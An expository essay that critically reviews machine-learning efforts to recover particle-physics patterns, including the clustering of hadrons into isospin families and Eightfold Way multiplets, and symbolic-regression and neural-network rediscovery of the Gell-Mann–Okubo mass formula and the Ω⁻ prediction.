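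Zytkow and Fischer (1996, *Incremental Discovery of Hidden Structure*) designed GELL-MANN, the most ambitious of these programs, to build models step by step. It postulated hidden objects, gave them properties and matched combinations of them with observed particles. Zytkow and Fischer used it to search for quark models on a large scale.

The arithmetic at the end of such a search is simple. If a proton contains two quarks of one kind and one of another, and a neutron has the opposite mixture, their charges give

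2u + d = 1
u + 2d = 0

The solution is u = 2/3 and d = −1/3, the charges that Gell-Mann and Zweig proposed in 1964. Choosing three quarks per baryon and how many kinds to allow is harder, because many other combinations also produce whole-number charges. GELL-MANN's designers supplied the idea that particles have parts, and the program searched among the possible arrangements. This is still far from a theory of how quarks interact. *Autonomous Discovery of Particle Physics Theories from Experimental Data* (Alexander, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes one of several recent systems whose goal is closer to such a theory.

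### Two ways to find baryon number

The NYU Abu Dhabi study covers more kinds of pattern than any of these programs. Isospin families, the multiplets of the Eightfold Way and Regge trajectories depend on masses or spins, which a list of reactions doesn't contain. A null space can show that the proton and the neutron both have baryon number 1, but not that their masses are nearly equal. It also can't represent quantities that don't simply add, such as total isospin or parity, which combines by multiplication.

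Schulte and Drew's older method is clearly better for baryon number. It gave an exact value for every particle on their list, including the proton, which appears among the mesons on the NYU Abu Dhabi study's map of direct decay products. Heavy baryons and mesons needed no special treatment, because the equations count how many particles of each kind a decay produces. For example, when a Λb decays into two protons, an antiproton and some mesons, the products' total baryon number is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1.

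The study's table of 0s and 1s had already discarded the information that this calculation needs. Counting only common decays, the Λ's row in that table would become the equation

Λ = p + n + π⁻ + π⁰

which gives the Λ a baryon number of 2. Writing its two decays as separate rows gives Λ = p + π⁻ and Λ = n + π⁰, and both equations give the correct value of 1. The Particle Data Group lists the decays separately, so the source that Abdelhaq and colleagues used contained enough information to calculate baryon number exactly.

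## Grouping hadrons by mass, spin and lifetime

Abdelhaq and colleagues used each particle's mass, spin and lifetime to look for isospin families and the multiplets of the Eightfold Way. They treated each particle as a point in three dimensions and used t-SNE to draw two-dimensional maps, K-means to divide the particles into a fixed number of groups, and hierarchical clustering to arrange them in a tree.

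### How t-SNE draws a map

t-SNE starts by turning distances into probabilities. If *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between particles *i* and *j*, then *j*'s share as a neighbour of *i* is

*p*(*j*|*i*) = exp(−*d*ᵢⱼ² / 2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−*d*ᵢₖ² / 2σᵢ²)

where the sum covers every particle *k* except *i* itself. The shares for each *i* add up to 1 and fall off quickly with distance. The width σᵢ determines how far away a particle can be and still count as a neighbour. The user controls it indirectly, by choosing a perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours each particle should have. The program adjusts each σᵢ until

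perplexity = 2^*H*, where *H* = −Σⱼ *p*(*j*|*i*) log₂ *p*(*j*|*i*)

Suppose the list has only the proton, neutron and Λ, and mass is the only column. The proton's mass differs from the neutron's by 1.3 MeV and from the Λ's by 177.4 MeV. With σ = 100 MeV, the neutron gets 83 per cent of the proton's probability and the Λ gets 17 per cent, for a perplexity of about 1.6. With σ = 50 MeV, the neutron gets 99.8 per cent. With σ = 1,000 MeV, the two get almost equal shares. The choice of perplexity therefore affects whether the Λ is treated as similar to the proton.

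The program then averages the two directions, so that each pair of particles has a single value:

*p*ᵢⱼ = (*p*(*j*|*i*) + *p*(*i*|*j*)) / 2*n*

Here *n* is the number of particles. Next, it places *n* points on a plane and calculates a similar share for each pair from their distance *e*ᵢⱼ on the map:

*q*ᵢⱼ = (1 + *e*ᵢⱼ²)⁻¹ / Σ (1 + *e*ₖₗ²)⁻¹

The sum covers all pairs. This function is a form of Student's t-distribution, which gives the method its "t", and it falls off much more slowly than the bell curve in the first formula. A plane has less room than a space with many dimensions, but the slower falloff keeps moderately different particles from crowding together by letting them move far apart.

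Finally, the program moves the points to make the two sets of shares as similar as possible. It minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

KL = Σ *p*ᵢⱼ log(*p*ᵢⱼ / *q*ᵢⱼ)

Separating two close neighbours makes this sum much larger, but misplacing two distant particles barely changes it, so long distances on a t-SNE map are unreliable. The program improves the map in small steps, so different starting positions can also lead to different maps.

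Abdelhaq and colleagues chose t-SNE over PCA because "most of the variance would be dominated by the spin", so they expected spin to influence the plot. Changing to t-SNE doesn't remove that influence, because t-SNE uses distances calculated from the same three columns.

### K-means and the silhouette score

K-means divides particles into *K* groups, and the user has to choose *K* in advance. The program picks *K* starting centres, assigns each particle to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its group, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. This reduces the within-cluster sum of squares:

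*W* = Σ (distance from each particle to its group's centre)²

The method works best when the groups are round and similar in size. It can give different results depending on the starting centres, and it assigns every particle to a group, even if the particle fits none of them well.

The silhouette score measures how well a particle fits its group. If *a* is the particle's average distance to the other members and *b* is its average distance to the members of the nearest other group, the score is

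*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

A score near 1 means the particle fits its group well, 0 means it is on the border between two groups, and a negative score means it is closer to another group. The score for a whole clustering is the average over all particles.

The proton shows why mass alone can't produce the Eightfold Way. Its average mass difference from the other seven members of the baryon octet is 243.3 MeV. Its average difference from the nine spin-1 mesons, such as the ρ and the K*, is only 100.5 MeV. Its silhouette score is therefore

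*s* = (100.5 − 243.3) / 243.3 ≈ −0.59

### Ward's rule

Hierarchical clustering doesn't require a number of groups in advance. It starts with every particle in its own group and keeps merging two groups until only one is left. Under Ward's rule, each step makes the merge that increases *W* the least. For groups *A* and *B*, with *n*_A and *n*_B members, the increase is

Δ*W* = *n*_A *n*_B / (*n*_A + *n*_B) × (distance between their centres)²

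The proton and the neutron are 1.30 MeV apart, so merging them adds ½ × 1.30² ≈ 0.85. Adding the Λ to that pair would cost about 20,800. With mass as the only column, the whole baryon octet merges in this order:

| Step | Merge | Increase in *W* (MeV²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Proton with neutron | 0.85 |
| 2 | Σ⁺ with Σ⁰ | 5.3 |
| 3 | Ξ⁰ with Ξ⁻ | 23.5 |
| 4 | Σ⁻ with the other two Σ | 27.7 |
| 5 | Λ with the three Σ | 4,502 |
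| 6 | The two Ξ with the Λ and Σ | 27,840 |
| 7 | Proton and neutron with the rest | 120,160 |

After step 4, the groups are exactly the octet's four isospin families: the two nucleons, the Λ on its own, the three Σ and the two Ξ. The next merge height is more than 160 times that of step 4, so this is an obvious place to cut the tree.

### The reported groups

Abdelhaq and colleagues first mapped the leptons and the lightest hadrons made of up and down quarks. The particles formed small clusters, and the hadron clusters matched isospin families. The proton and neutron formed one cluster, the Δ baryons another, the pions a third and the ρ mesons a fourth.

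For the Eightfold Way, the physicists mapped the 36 hadrons in their table together with the leptons and coloured the points by K-means cluster, with *K* = 5. Four clusters correspond to the baryon octet, the baryon decuplet and the two meson nonets. The fifth contains the electron and the neutrinos, but not the muon or the tau. The silhouette score was 0.6 on the map and 0.5 for the original data, which the physicists interpret to mean that the clusters are well separated and that the map makes the separation clearer.

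The meson groups have nine members because the group of eight (the octet) and the group of one (the singlet) mix in nature. *Hadrons in group expansion* (2025) reports that multiplets must mix as their flavour symmetries break. The physical η and η′, for example, are both mixtures of the octet and the singlet.

The physicists also built a tree using Ward's rule. Its large branches match the multiplets of the Eightfold Way, and the physicists report that the smaller branches within them mirror the isospin families. Unlike the K-means result, the tree shows both levels of the classification at once.

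### Sorting by spin alone

Of the 36 hadrons, nine have spin 0, eight have spin 1/2, nine have spin 1 and ten have spin 3/2. These four groups are exactly the four multiplets, so sorting the table by spin puts every hadron in the correct multiplet without using mass, lifetime or machine learning.

Sorting by spin keeps the members of a multiplet together because flavour symmetry replaces one kind of quark with another without changing the spins. All members therefore have the same spin and parity, as Particle Data Group's *Charmed baryons* (2018) notes for baryons. But many multiplets share a spin, so the sort separates them only because the table has one multiplet for each value. If the table had included the Λ(1405), which has spin 1/2 but isn't in the octet, sorting by spin would have grouped it with the octet.

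Removing spin shows how much the other two columns contribute. The calculation here uses the table's masses and the logarithms of its lifetimes, with the proton at its assigned value and both columns standardised. For 32 of the 36 hadrons, the nearest neighbour is still in the same multiplet. But for 28 of these it is simply another member of the same isospin family (counting antiparticles with their particles), which says little about the larger groups. The other four hadrons have neighbours from the wrong multiplet:

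| Hadron | Nearest by mass and lifetime | Nearest when spin is added |
|---|---|---|
| η′ | φ | η |
| φ | η′ | K* |
| Σ⁰ | Δ | Σ⁺ |
| Ω⁻ | Ξ⁻ | Ξ* |

Adding spin corrects all four errors. The Ω⁻ is the most famous member of the decuplet, but its long lifetime makes it look more like a heavier version of the Ξ⁻.

Abdelhaq and colleagues anticipated this objection and included leptons because all six have spin 1/2, like the baryon octet. If spin were all that mattered, the leptons would join the octet, but the electron and neutrinos formed a separate group. This shows that the program used more than spin, but it is a weak test of the multiplets because these four leptons are very easy to tell from any hadron. They have almost no mass by comparison, and they don't decay. A spin-1/2 hadron from outside the octet, such as the Λ(1405), would have been a much harder test.

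The muon and the tau are a problem for this argument. K-means has to put every particle in a group, and the five groups are the four multiplets and the light leptons. If the muon and the tau aren't with the light leptons, each must be in a group with hadrons. The physicists don't specify which ones. On the scale used above, the muon is much closer to the charged pions than to any baryon, because its mass and lifetime are similar to theirs. If the program grouped it with the pions, as physicists once did, one of the multiplets contains a lepton.

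The physicists attribute the position of the muon and tau to their "larger mass differences". This can't be right for the muon, which is 105 MeV heavier than the electron, because the Λ is 177 MeV heavier than the proton and is still in the same group as the proton. Using the logarithm of the mass doesn't help either, because the electron is about 200 times lighter than the muon but at least several hundred thousand times heavier than any neutrino. The electron and neutrinos are all stable, however, so the separation meant to answer the spin objection probably depends on the lifetimes invented for them.

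### Five groups and a score of 0.6

Someone who already knew the answer, four multiplets and one set of leptons, would choose five groups. Abdelhaq and colleagues acknowledge that K-means needs the number in advance, and present the tree as a "fully unsupervised" alternative. They could also have used a standard way to select *K*, which is to calculate the silhouette score for a range of values and choose the value with the highest score. They report a score only for five, so readers can't tell whether five groups fit the data better than, say, three or eight.

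t-SNE tends to make groups look more separate than they are, so the increase from 0.5 to 0.6 isn't additional evidence for the multiplets. In *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved that a map with a perfect silhouette score of 1 can come from data with a score as close to 0 as one likes. This is possible because adding the same constant *C* to every squared distance in the first formula multiplies each term in the numerator and denominator by exp(−*C* / 2σᵢ²). This factor cancels, so the shares and the map stay the same.

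Adding the same constant to every squared distance can greatly lower the silhouette score, even though t-SNE would draw the same map. If members of the same group are 1 unit apart and two groups are 10 units apart, each particle scores (10 − 1) / 10 = 0.9. Adding 10,000 to every squared distance changes the distances to about 100.005 within groups and 100.5 between them, and the score falls to about 0.005.

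Such an extreme case can't occur in the particle study, because it needs data where every point is almost equally far from every other, and three-dimensional space has room for only four equidistant points. The score of 0.5 for the original data also indicates that the groups are real, although spin would produce them anyway. The 0.5 is the score that describes the particles, since the 0.6 was calculated from a plot of them.

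Researchers who study these methods generally advise against using a map to measure how far apart groups are. *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) concludes from earlier experiments that t-SNE works well for finding clusters, but not for judging how far apart known classes are. *Low-dimensional embeddings of high-dimensional data* (De Bodt, Diaz-Papkovich and colleagues, 2025) recommends clustering the original data and using flat maps only to explore and communicate. The NYU Abu Dhabi physicists don't specify whether they ran K-means on the three columns or on the map's two coordinates. If they used the map, any distortion in it also affected the groups.

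The data had only three columns, so the physicists didn't really need a map. A plot of mass against lifetime, with a different colour for each spin, would show all the data without distortion. They had already plotted mass against lifetime, with colours for baryon number, to separate strong decays from weak ones.

### Missing settings

Abdelhaq and colleagues give the formulas for t-SNE but not the perplexity, the starting positions or how they scaled the columns. Jeon and colleagues reviewed 136 papers on visual data analysis, 75 of which used t-SNE, and found that almost none of the studies they examined reported such settings.

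Perplexity matters more than usual here because there are so few particles. The four families in the isospin map have 12 members, and the six leptons bring the total to 18. A common default perplexity is 30, but each particle has only 17 neighbours. In *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE*, Li and Mossel (2026) proved that if the perplexity is at least *n* − 1, where *n* is the number of particles, the best possible map puts every particle at the same point. This is because all of a particle's neighbours then have equal weight, and more than three points on a plane can match equal weights only if they are all in the same place. Someone therefore had to choose a lower perplexity for the isospin map.

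A very low perplexity causes the opposite problem. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) ran t-SNE on 500 random points in 100 dimensions. At a perplexity of 2, the map seemed to show dramatic clusters, although the data had none. An isospin family has between one and four members, so a map that separates such families needs a fairly low perplexity. The small clusters in the study reflect at least some real similarities, such as the close masses of the proton and neutron. But the physicists don't report trying other settings, so readers can't tell whether the clusters would still appear.

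t-SNE also hides outliers. In a large data set, according to Bergam and colleagues, no finished map can put one point further from the rest than about 3.3 times the width of the rest, however extreme the point is in the original data. Each particle's shares have to add up to 1, so even an isolated particle has neighbours that the map must try to keep nearby. This may be why the proton appears beside the neutron despite its invented lifetime.

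### Isospin as a list of similar masses

The isospin map has the same weakness as the larger one. Sorting by spin would perfectly separate the families it shows, because the pions have spin 0, the proton and neutron spin 1/2, the ρ mesons spin 1 and the Δ baryons spin 3/2.

The tree is better evidence because it has to divide hadrons with the same spin. Within the baryon octet, mass is enough to do this, as the worked example shows. The first four merges don't involve spin, lifetime or any information about forces. The program has found that some hadrons have nearly equal masses, a real pattern in the data that also first led physicists to notice isospin.

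Similar masses are only a rough guide to isospin. The ω meson has the same spin as the ρ and is only about 7 MeV heavier, a smaller difference than that between the lightest and heaviest Σ. But the ω forms its own isospin family because it exists only with charge 0, while the ρ also comes in positive and negative forms. The physicists left charge out of the inputs, so a tree built from mass and spin will join the ω to the ρ mesons before it joins either to anything else.

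Including lifetimes makes the grouping worse, because the Σ⁰ decays so much faster than the other two Σ. With standardised columns and logarithms of the lifetimes, Ward's rule splits the Σ family of the 36 hadrons, joining the Σ⁺ and Σ⁻ with the Λ, and then with the two Ξ, before the Σ⁰ joins any of them. Without logarithms, the proton's assigned lifetime dominates the column, and the three Σ stay together. If the study's tree did keep them together, lifetime can't have contributed much to it.

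Physicists also use isospin to predict how particles interact, which they can't do from a list of masses. For example, isospin implies that at the energy of the Δ resonance, a positive pion is three times as likely as a negative one to interact with a proton. Experiments in the 1950s found a ratio close to this. A program can't make such a prediction just by grouping the four Δ baryons together, and in this case the table had already given all four the same values.

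### Adding charm

A fourth kind of quark, charm, extends the flavour symmetry from SU(3) to SU(4). The possible combinations of quarks then form larger multiplets:

Baryons: 4 ⊗ 4 ⊗ 4 = 20 ⊕ 20 ⊕ 20 ⊕ 4
Mesons: 4 ⊗ 4̄ = 15 ⊕ 1

Each of these SU(4) multiplets contains several SU(3) multiplets, layered by number of charm quarks. The 20 spin-1/2 baryons consist of eight with no charm quarks (the octet), nine with one (a group of six and a group of three), and three with two.

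Abdelhaq and colleagues mapped light and heavy hadrons together and found that the clearest clusters were still SU(3) multiplets. They report that multiplets from the same SU(4) group tended to be closer together, so the larger symmetry was visible, "albeit more weakly".

The masses of the quarks explain the weaker result. The up and down quarks have masses of a few MeV, the strange quark about 95 MeV and the charm quark about 1,270 MeV. The strong force has its own energy scale of a few hundred MeV, which accounts for most of the mass of a light hadron. Replacing an up quark with a strange quark therefore changes a hadron moderately, while replacing a strange quark with a charm quark changes it drastically. The second replacement turns the Λ into the Λc⁺, which is 1,171 MeV heavier, an increase greater than the mass of the proton.

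The physicists call SU(4) an approximate symmetry and describe the charm quark's mass as close to the scale of the strong force. Both descriptions are generous, as the mass is several times that scale and the Particle Data Group's *Charmed baryons* (2020) states that SU(4) is "not a good approximate symmetry", though it is useful for keeping track of the SU(3) multiplets. The group's 2018 version similarly states that the symmetry is badly broken but can still be used to classify hadrons.

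The evidence for SU(4) is also weaker than for the smaller groups, because it depends on distances between clusters on the map. Wattenberg and colleagues tested whether such distances are reliable, using three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. At low perplexities, the three looked equally far apart. A perplexity of 50 showed the distances well, but when the clusters had 200 points each, no perplexity they tried did. They conclude that distances between well-separated clusters "may mean nothing". Even if the distances in the particle map are meaningful, spin is a simpler explanation than SU(4), since the multiplets in each of its baryon groups have the same spin.

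The singly charmed baryons with spin 1/2 would be a good test, because they form a group of six and a group of three that overlap in mass. The Σc, in the group of six, has a mass of about 2,454 MeV, only 14 MeV less than the Ξc⁺ in the group of three. Their lifetimes differ clearly, because the Σc decays through the strong force and the Ξc⁺ through the weak force. But the Ωc, also in the group of six, decays through the weak force too, and it is closer to the Ξc⁺ than to the Σc in mass, spin and lifetime taken together. These three properties are therefore not enough to recover the two groups reliably. Abdelhaq and colleagues mention both groups but give no score for how well the program separated them.

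### How strong the claims about strangeness and charm are

In the paper's abstract, Abdelhaq and colleagues list strangeness and charm among the conserved quantities they identified, but in the conclusion they report only "indications" of strange, charm and bottom quantum numbers. The stronger claim reappeared three months later in the abstract of Piantadosi's Cambridge seminar, which lists strangeness among the features that "emerge directly from the data".

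"Indications" is the more accurate word. In the July slides, Abdelhaq and colleagues drew an arrow from the SU(3) and isospin groups to the strange quark. The reasoning is that if a large group contains several isospin families with different masses, some other property must distinguish them. The worked tree for the baryon octet supports this. Stopping after step 5 leaves three groups: the proton and neutron, the Λ and Σ, and the Ξ, with strangeness 0, −1 and −2 respectively. A person who saw these groups could reasonably suspect a hidden number that changes by one at each level, and the roughly equal mass steps in the decuplet are even more suggestive.

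The program doesn't output strangeness, and for mesons the inputs can't determine it. The K⁺ has strangeness +1 and the K⁻ has −1, but their masses, spins and lifetimes are identical, so no method can distinguish them using only these three columns. The φ is also misleading because it is the heaviest meson in its group but has a strangeness of 0, since it consists mostly of a strange quark and a strange antiquark. The analysis also can't show that strangeness is conserved, because conservation is a statement about reactions and the table doesn't include any.

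Charmed hadrons are much heavier than the others, so a program that uses mass will put them in separate groups. The grouping shows that there's a class of heavy hadrons, which is a reasonable hint of a new kind of constituent, but it doesn't assign a charm value to each particle or show that any force conserves total charm. The paper's discussion of multiplets reports no result for bottom. The slides mention including hadrons with bottom quarks, but SU(4) has room for only four kinds of quark, and a fifth would require SU(5).

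The analysis also doesn't identify a symmetry group, as the physicists acknowledge. Cluster sizes aren't enough to identify one, because SU(2), the group of isospin, has a multiplet of every size, including eight and ten. The smaller branches of the tree are more informative. SU(3) predicts that an octet contains isospin families with 1, 2, 2 and 3 members, and that a decuplet contains families with 1, 2, 3 and 4. A program could have tested whether SU(3) fits by comparing the sizes of these branches with the known multiplets of different groups.

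Programs that do identify groups start with a different kind of input. Forestano, Matchev and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying the Group-Theoretic Structure of Machine-Learned Symmetries*, gave theirs a known function, such as the length of a vector with four complex components, and 300 random vectors. The program looked for matrices **J** for which the small change

**x** → **x** + ε**Jx**

leaves the function the same. It also required the matrices to form a closed set, meaning that for any two of them, **J**₁**J**₂ − **J**₂**J**₁ is a combination of matrices in the set. The largest set it found had 16 matrices, and at most four of them could all commute with one another, meaning that the order of multiplication didn't matter. Both numbers are correct for the group U(4). A table of masses, spins and lifetimes has no equivalent of the vectors or the function, so this method can't be applied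 to it directly. Someone would first have to propose that the proton and neutron are components of a single object, as Heisenberg did in 1932.

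## Mass formulas and the prediction of missing particles

The Eightfold Way sorts hadrons into groups of eight and ten, and its symmetry also relates the masses within a group. In 1962 Gell-Mann used that relation to predict the Ω⁻, a particle nobody had seen. Abdelhaq and colleagues had the Ω⁻ in their data from the start, and they attempted neither a mass formula nor a prediction. Other researchers have tried to get machines to produce both.

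### The Gell-Mann–Okubo formula

If SU(3) flavour symmetry were exact, all eight baryons of the octet would have the same mass. In his 1961 report, *The Eightfold Way*, Gell-Mann added a term that breaks the symmetry and splits the octet into isospin families. Susumu Okubo derived a formula for the masses in any multiplet in *Note on unitary symmetry in strong interactions* (1962):

*M* = *a* + *bY* + *c*[*I*(*I* + 1) − *Y*²/4]

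*Y* is hypercharge (baryon number plus strangeness), *I* is isospin, and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants that physicists fit separately for each multiplet.

The formula depends on an assumption about how the symmetry breaks. Okubo (1980), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, describes it as treating the symmetry-breaking part of the mass as one component of an octet. In terms of quarks, this roughly means that the strange quark is heavier than the other two and that its extra mass has only a simple, first-order effect. Without the assumption, the octet would have four constants for its four family masses, and any masses at all would fit. With three constants, the four masses have to satisfy one relation. The formula gives

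N = *a* + *b* + *c*/2
Λ = *a*
Σ = *a* + 2*c*
Ξ = *a* − *b* + *c*/2

where N is the average mass of the proton and neutron. Eliminating the constants leaves

2(N + Ξ) = 3Λ + Σ

With average masses of 939, 1116, 1193 and 1318 MeV, the left side is 2(939 + 1318) = 4514 MeV and the right side is 3 × 1116 + 1193 = 4541 MeV. The two sides differ by 0.6 per cent, although the masses range over 379 MeV. Someone who knew only the first three masses could have predicted a Ξ mass of 1331.5 MeV, which is 13.5 MeV too high.

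The scheme had predicted a missing member before the Ω⁻. In the 1961 report, Gell-Mann placed the pions and kaons in another octet, which needed one more meson with isospin 0. Physicists applied the formula to the squares of meson masses, as Gell-Mann recalled in *1962 International Conference at Geneva and the birth of quarks*. This gives 4K² = 3η² + π² and a mass of about 567 MeV for the missing meson. The η, which experimenters found in 1961, has a mass of 548 MeV.

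### How Gell-Mann predicted the Ω⁻

The formula is even more restrictive in the decuplet, where every family satisfies *Y* = 2*I* − 2. Substituting *I* = *Y*/2 + 1 reduces the bracket to 3*Y*/2 + 2, so

*M* = (*a* + 2*c*) + (*b* + 3*c*/2)*Y*

This is a straight line, so the mass should rise by the same amount each time hypercharge falls by one.

| Family | Members | Isospin | Hypercharge | Average charge | Mass (MeV) | Step (MeV) |
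|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Δ | 4 | 3/2 | 1 | +1/2 | 1232 | |
| Σ* | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1385 | 153 |
| Ξ* | 2 | 1/2 | −1 | −1/2 | 1533 | 148 |
| Ω⁻ | 1 | 0 | −2 | −1 | 1672 | 139 |

Experimenters reported the new Ξ* at a conference in Geneva in 1962. Gell-Mann saw that the two known mass steps were equal and went to the blackboard to predict a single particle of strangeness −3. In his excitement he first wrote that it would be neutral, but he later corrected this. He remembered the predicted mass as 1670 or 1675 MeV. *Baryon Spectroscopy and the Omega Minus* (Samios, 1994) gives it as 1680 MeV.

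It was a bold guess at the time. Samios recalls that nobody knew the spin of the Ξ*, physicists had evidence for very few multiplets, and there were rival schemes based on other symmetry groups. Ne'eman was also considering where to put the new resonances, and according to the physics blog Backreaction (2006), several multiplets could have held them. The equal steps in mass were a good reason to choose the decuplet. The physicist Harry Lipkin, in a passage quoted by Science 2.0, credits a paper by Sheldon Glashow and Jun John Sakurai with proposing the particle before Gell-Mann did.

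Experimenters could also use the predicted mass to work out what to look for. To decay through the strong force, a baryon of strangeness −3 would have to produce something like a Ξ and a kaon, which together weigh about 1815 MeV. A particle of 1680 MeV is too light for that, so it would have to decay through the weak force and would live long enough to leave a visible track a few centimetres long. The other nine members of the decuplet decay almost instantly. The Ω⁻'s long lifetime, which sets it apart from them in the NYU Abu Dhabi data, follows in the theory from its membership in the decuplet.

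Samios's group at Brookhaven fired negative kaons into a bubble chamber, a tank of liquid hydrogen in which charged particles leave trails of bubbles. The group took about 100,000 photographs, and the first Ω⁻ turned up during Samios's shift at the scanning table. Physics Today's *Omega minus* (1964) gives its mass as 1686 ± 12 MeV, its charge as −1 and its strangeness as −3.

### Programs that recover the formula

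In *Discover the Gell-Mann-Okubo formula with machine learning* (2022), Zhang, Ma and colleagues used symbolic regression, in which a program searches for both a formula and its constants. They gave the program the average mass, isospin and hypercharge of each of the eight isospin families in the octet and decuplet. It began with very short expressions made from these quantities, free constants and the four arithmetic operations. It then lengthened the ones that fitted best, while "physics filters" removed expressions that the researchers considered meaningless.

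For the octet, Zhang and colleagues accepted

*M* = 1111.5 − 189.5*Y* + 80*I*²

For these baryons, this formula is equivalent to the Gell-Mann–Okubo formula, although it looks different. Every family in the octet satisfies *Y*²/4 = *I* − *I*², so the bracket in the Gell-Mann–Okubo formula equals 2*I*². With *c* = 40, the two expressions agree for all eight particles. This is a success for the search, since nothing in its list of operations favoured that combination.

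The program also found an expression with *I*³ in place of *I*², which has the same number of constants and fits better. Its χ², a measure of misfit, is 5.26, compared with 30.39 for the correct formula. Zhang and colleagues rightly rejected it on physical grounds, but a program that ranked formulas only by length and accuracy would have returned it.

To find a single formula for both multiplets, they let the program fit four constants to each:

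*M* = *C*₁ − *C*₂*Y* − *C*₃*Y*² + *C*₄*I*(*I* + 1)

Four constants can fit the octet's four masses exactly, so the excellent octet fit is not evidence for this form. The Gell-Mann–Okubo formula also requires *C*₃ to be a quarter of *C*₄. The octet fit gives *C*₄ = 38.50, a quarter of which is 9.63, but it gives *C*₃ = 16.38. The difference is a quarter of the 27 MeV mismatch from the octet relation. Zhang and colleagues imposed the ratio afterwards, arguing that the longer formula should reduce to the simpler ones they had already found.

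In *Discovering the Gell-Mann-Okubo Formula with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, He, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried a type of neural network that learns an adjustable curve for each connection. Researchers can replace the curves with simple functions, such as squares, and read off a formula. The inputs were again isospin and hypercharge. In most tests, they copied each average mass 1,000 times to steady the training. They acknowledge that this adds no information. The copying also makes their reported test errors uninformative, because a test set drawn from the copies contains the same few masses as the training set.

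The decuplet formulas illustrate a deeper problem. Since *Y* = 2*I* − 2 for every family,

*I*(*I* + 1) − *Y*²/4 − 3*Y*/2 − 2 = 0

and anyone can add any multiple of the left side to a formula without changing a single predicted mass. All five expressions below come from the two papers, and their predictions agree to within 0.3 MeV.

| Expression for the decuplet | Origin |
|---|---|
| 1385.60 − 150.30*Y* − 3.50*Y*² | Zhang and colleagues, accepted |
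| 1385.60 − 143.30*Y* − 7.00*IY* | Zhang and colleagues, rejected |
| 689.54 − 672.34*Y* − 90.51*Y*² + 348.03*I*(*I* + 1) | Zhang and colleagues, form shared with the octet |
| 1358.48 − 174.21*Y* − 8.67*Y*² + 20.66*I*² + 6.65*I* | He and colleagues, network output |
| 689.73 − 672.27*Y* − 90.51*Y*² + 348.03*I*(*I* + 1) | He and colleagues, after rearranging |

Zhang and colleagues rejected the second expression because it multiplies isospin by hypercharge, which they regard as separate degrees of freedom. For the decuplet, it is algebraically identical to the expression they accepted.

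He and colleagues derived their final formula from the network's output by adding and subtracting 327.37*I*(*I* + 1) by hand. Nothing in the output singles out that number, but it brings the coefficient of *I*(*I* + 1) to 348.03, the value in the 2022 paper. The match between the two papers is therefore not independent confirmation. They describe the method in their abstract as working "without imposing theoretical priors", but they present this algebra as a way "to approximate the target form".

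He and colleagues compared their network's octet formula with the results of other methods. The network's formula has a typical error of 1.10 MeV, against 3.18 MeV for an ordinary least-squares fit of the Gell-Mann–Okubo formula, but it has four constants instead of three, and four are enough to reduce the error to zero. Its coefficients, 39.14 and 17.03, also don't have the required ratio of four to one. PySR, an existing symbolic-regression program, returned 1111.50 − 189.50*Y* + 80.00*I*² after rounding, which is the same as Zhang and colleagues' octet formula. He and colleagues wrongly marked this as not resembling the Gell-Mann–Okubo formula, although it equals the least-squares fit of that formula for every baryon in the octet.

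Their best test leaves out the Ω⁻. He and colleagues trained a network on the other three decuplet families, with random noise added to the masses to represent experimental uncertainty, and obtained

*M* = 1383.39 − 147.62*Y*

This gives the Ω⁻ a mass of 1678.63 MeV, within 7 MeV of the measured value. The test is a fair reconstruction of the 1962 prediction, but a very easy one, because an ordinary straight-line fit to the three average masses gives 1684 MeV, only about 12 MeV too high. The network's line comes closer even though it fits the three training masses less well (a typical error of 2.6 MeV, compared with 1.2 MeV), so its advantage is probably luck.

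Both papers start from a point that the NYU Abu Dhabi study did not reach. Zhang and colleagues defend supplying isospin and hypercharge by pointing out, correctly, that physicists had both concepts before they had the formula. The researchers also told the programs which baryons belong together. The remaining task was to find a short expression that fits four numbers, and choosing among the candidates still required knowledge of the theory.

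### Predicting masses without a formula

Other researchers have trained programs to predict masses directly, without a formula. In *Baryons from Mesons* (2020), Gal, Jejjala and colleagues trained a neural network and a Gaussian process on 196 mesons and tested them on 43 baryons. A Gaussian process predicts a value from similar training examples and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. Unlike Abdelhaq and colleagues, they assumed that hadrons are made of quarks, since their inputs were the number of quarks and antiquarks of each kind, plus isospin, spin and parity.

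The average error was 9.7 per cent for the network and 3.4 per cent for the Gaussian process. Adding up a standard effective mass for each quark gave an error of 8.6 per cent, so only the Gaussian process improved on simple addition. But it did worst on three pentaquarks, more exotic particles that contain four quarks and an antiquark. Its error there was 21.3 per cent, compared with 3.7 for the network and 6.5 for addition.

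Yüksel, Bahtiyar and Soydaner (2026) later examined this kind of failure in detail in *Extrapolation and explainability in hadron mass predictions with machine learning*. They trained four models on ordinary mesons and baryons. Their data covered 432 hadrons with 15 inputs each: ten quark and antiquark counts, spin, parity, isospin, charge, and an index that ranks otherwise identical hadrons by mass. They repeatedly held out a random fifth of these hadrons for testing. They also kept 39 others entirely separate: 17 exotic candidates, 13 heavy baryons with measured masses and nine heavy baryons not yet observed.

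The table gives the typical (root mean square) errors in MeV. The second-to-last column covers the 30 separate hadrons with known masses, and the last column covers the three doubly charmed baryons among them.

| Model | Random test | Separate hadrons | Doubly charmed baryons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 198 | 294 | 168 |
| Gaussian process | 169 | 781 | 443 |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 175 | 844 | about 1180 |
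| LightGBM (decision trees) | 176 | 878 | about 1180 |

The neural network has the largest error on the random test but by far the smallest on the separate hadrons. A good score on randomly held-out particles is therefore a poor guide to how well a model will do on new kinds of particle. The random test is probably also easier than it looks, because a held-out hadron often has an isospin partner of nearly the same mass in the training data.

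Yüksel and colleagues attribute each failure to how the model works. A decision tree sorts hadrons with a series of yes-or-no tests and predicts the same mass for every hadron in a final group. No hadron in the training data has more than one charm quark, so the trees learned only to separate hadrons with no charm quarks from hadrons with one. A baryon with two charm quarks therefore follows the same path as a baryon with one, and the error of about 1180 MeV is close to the mass of the second charm quark.

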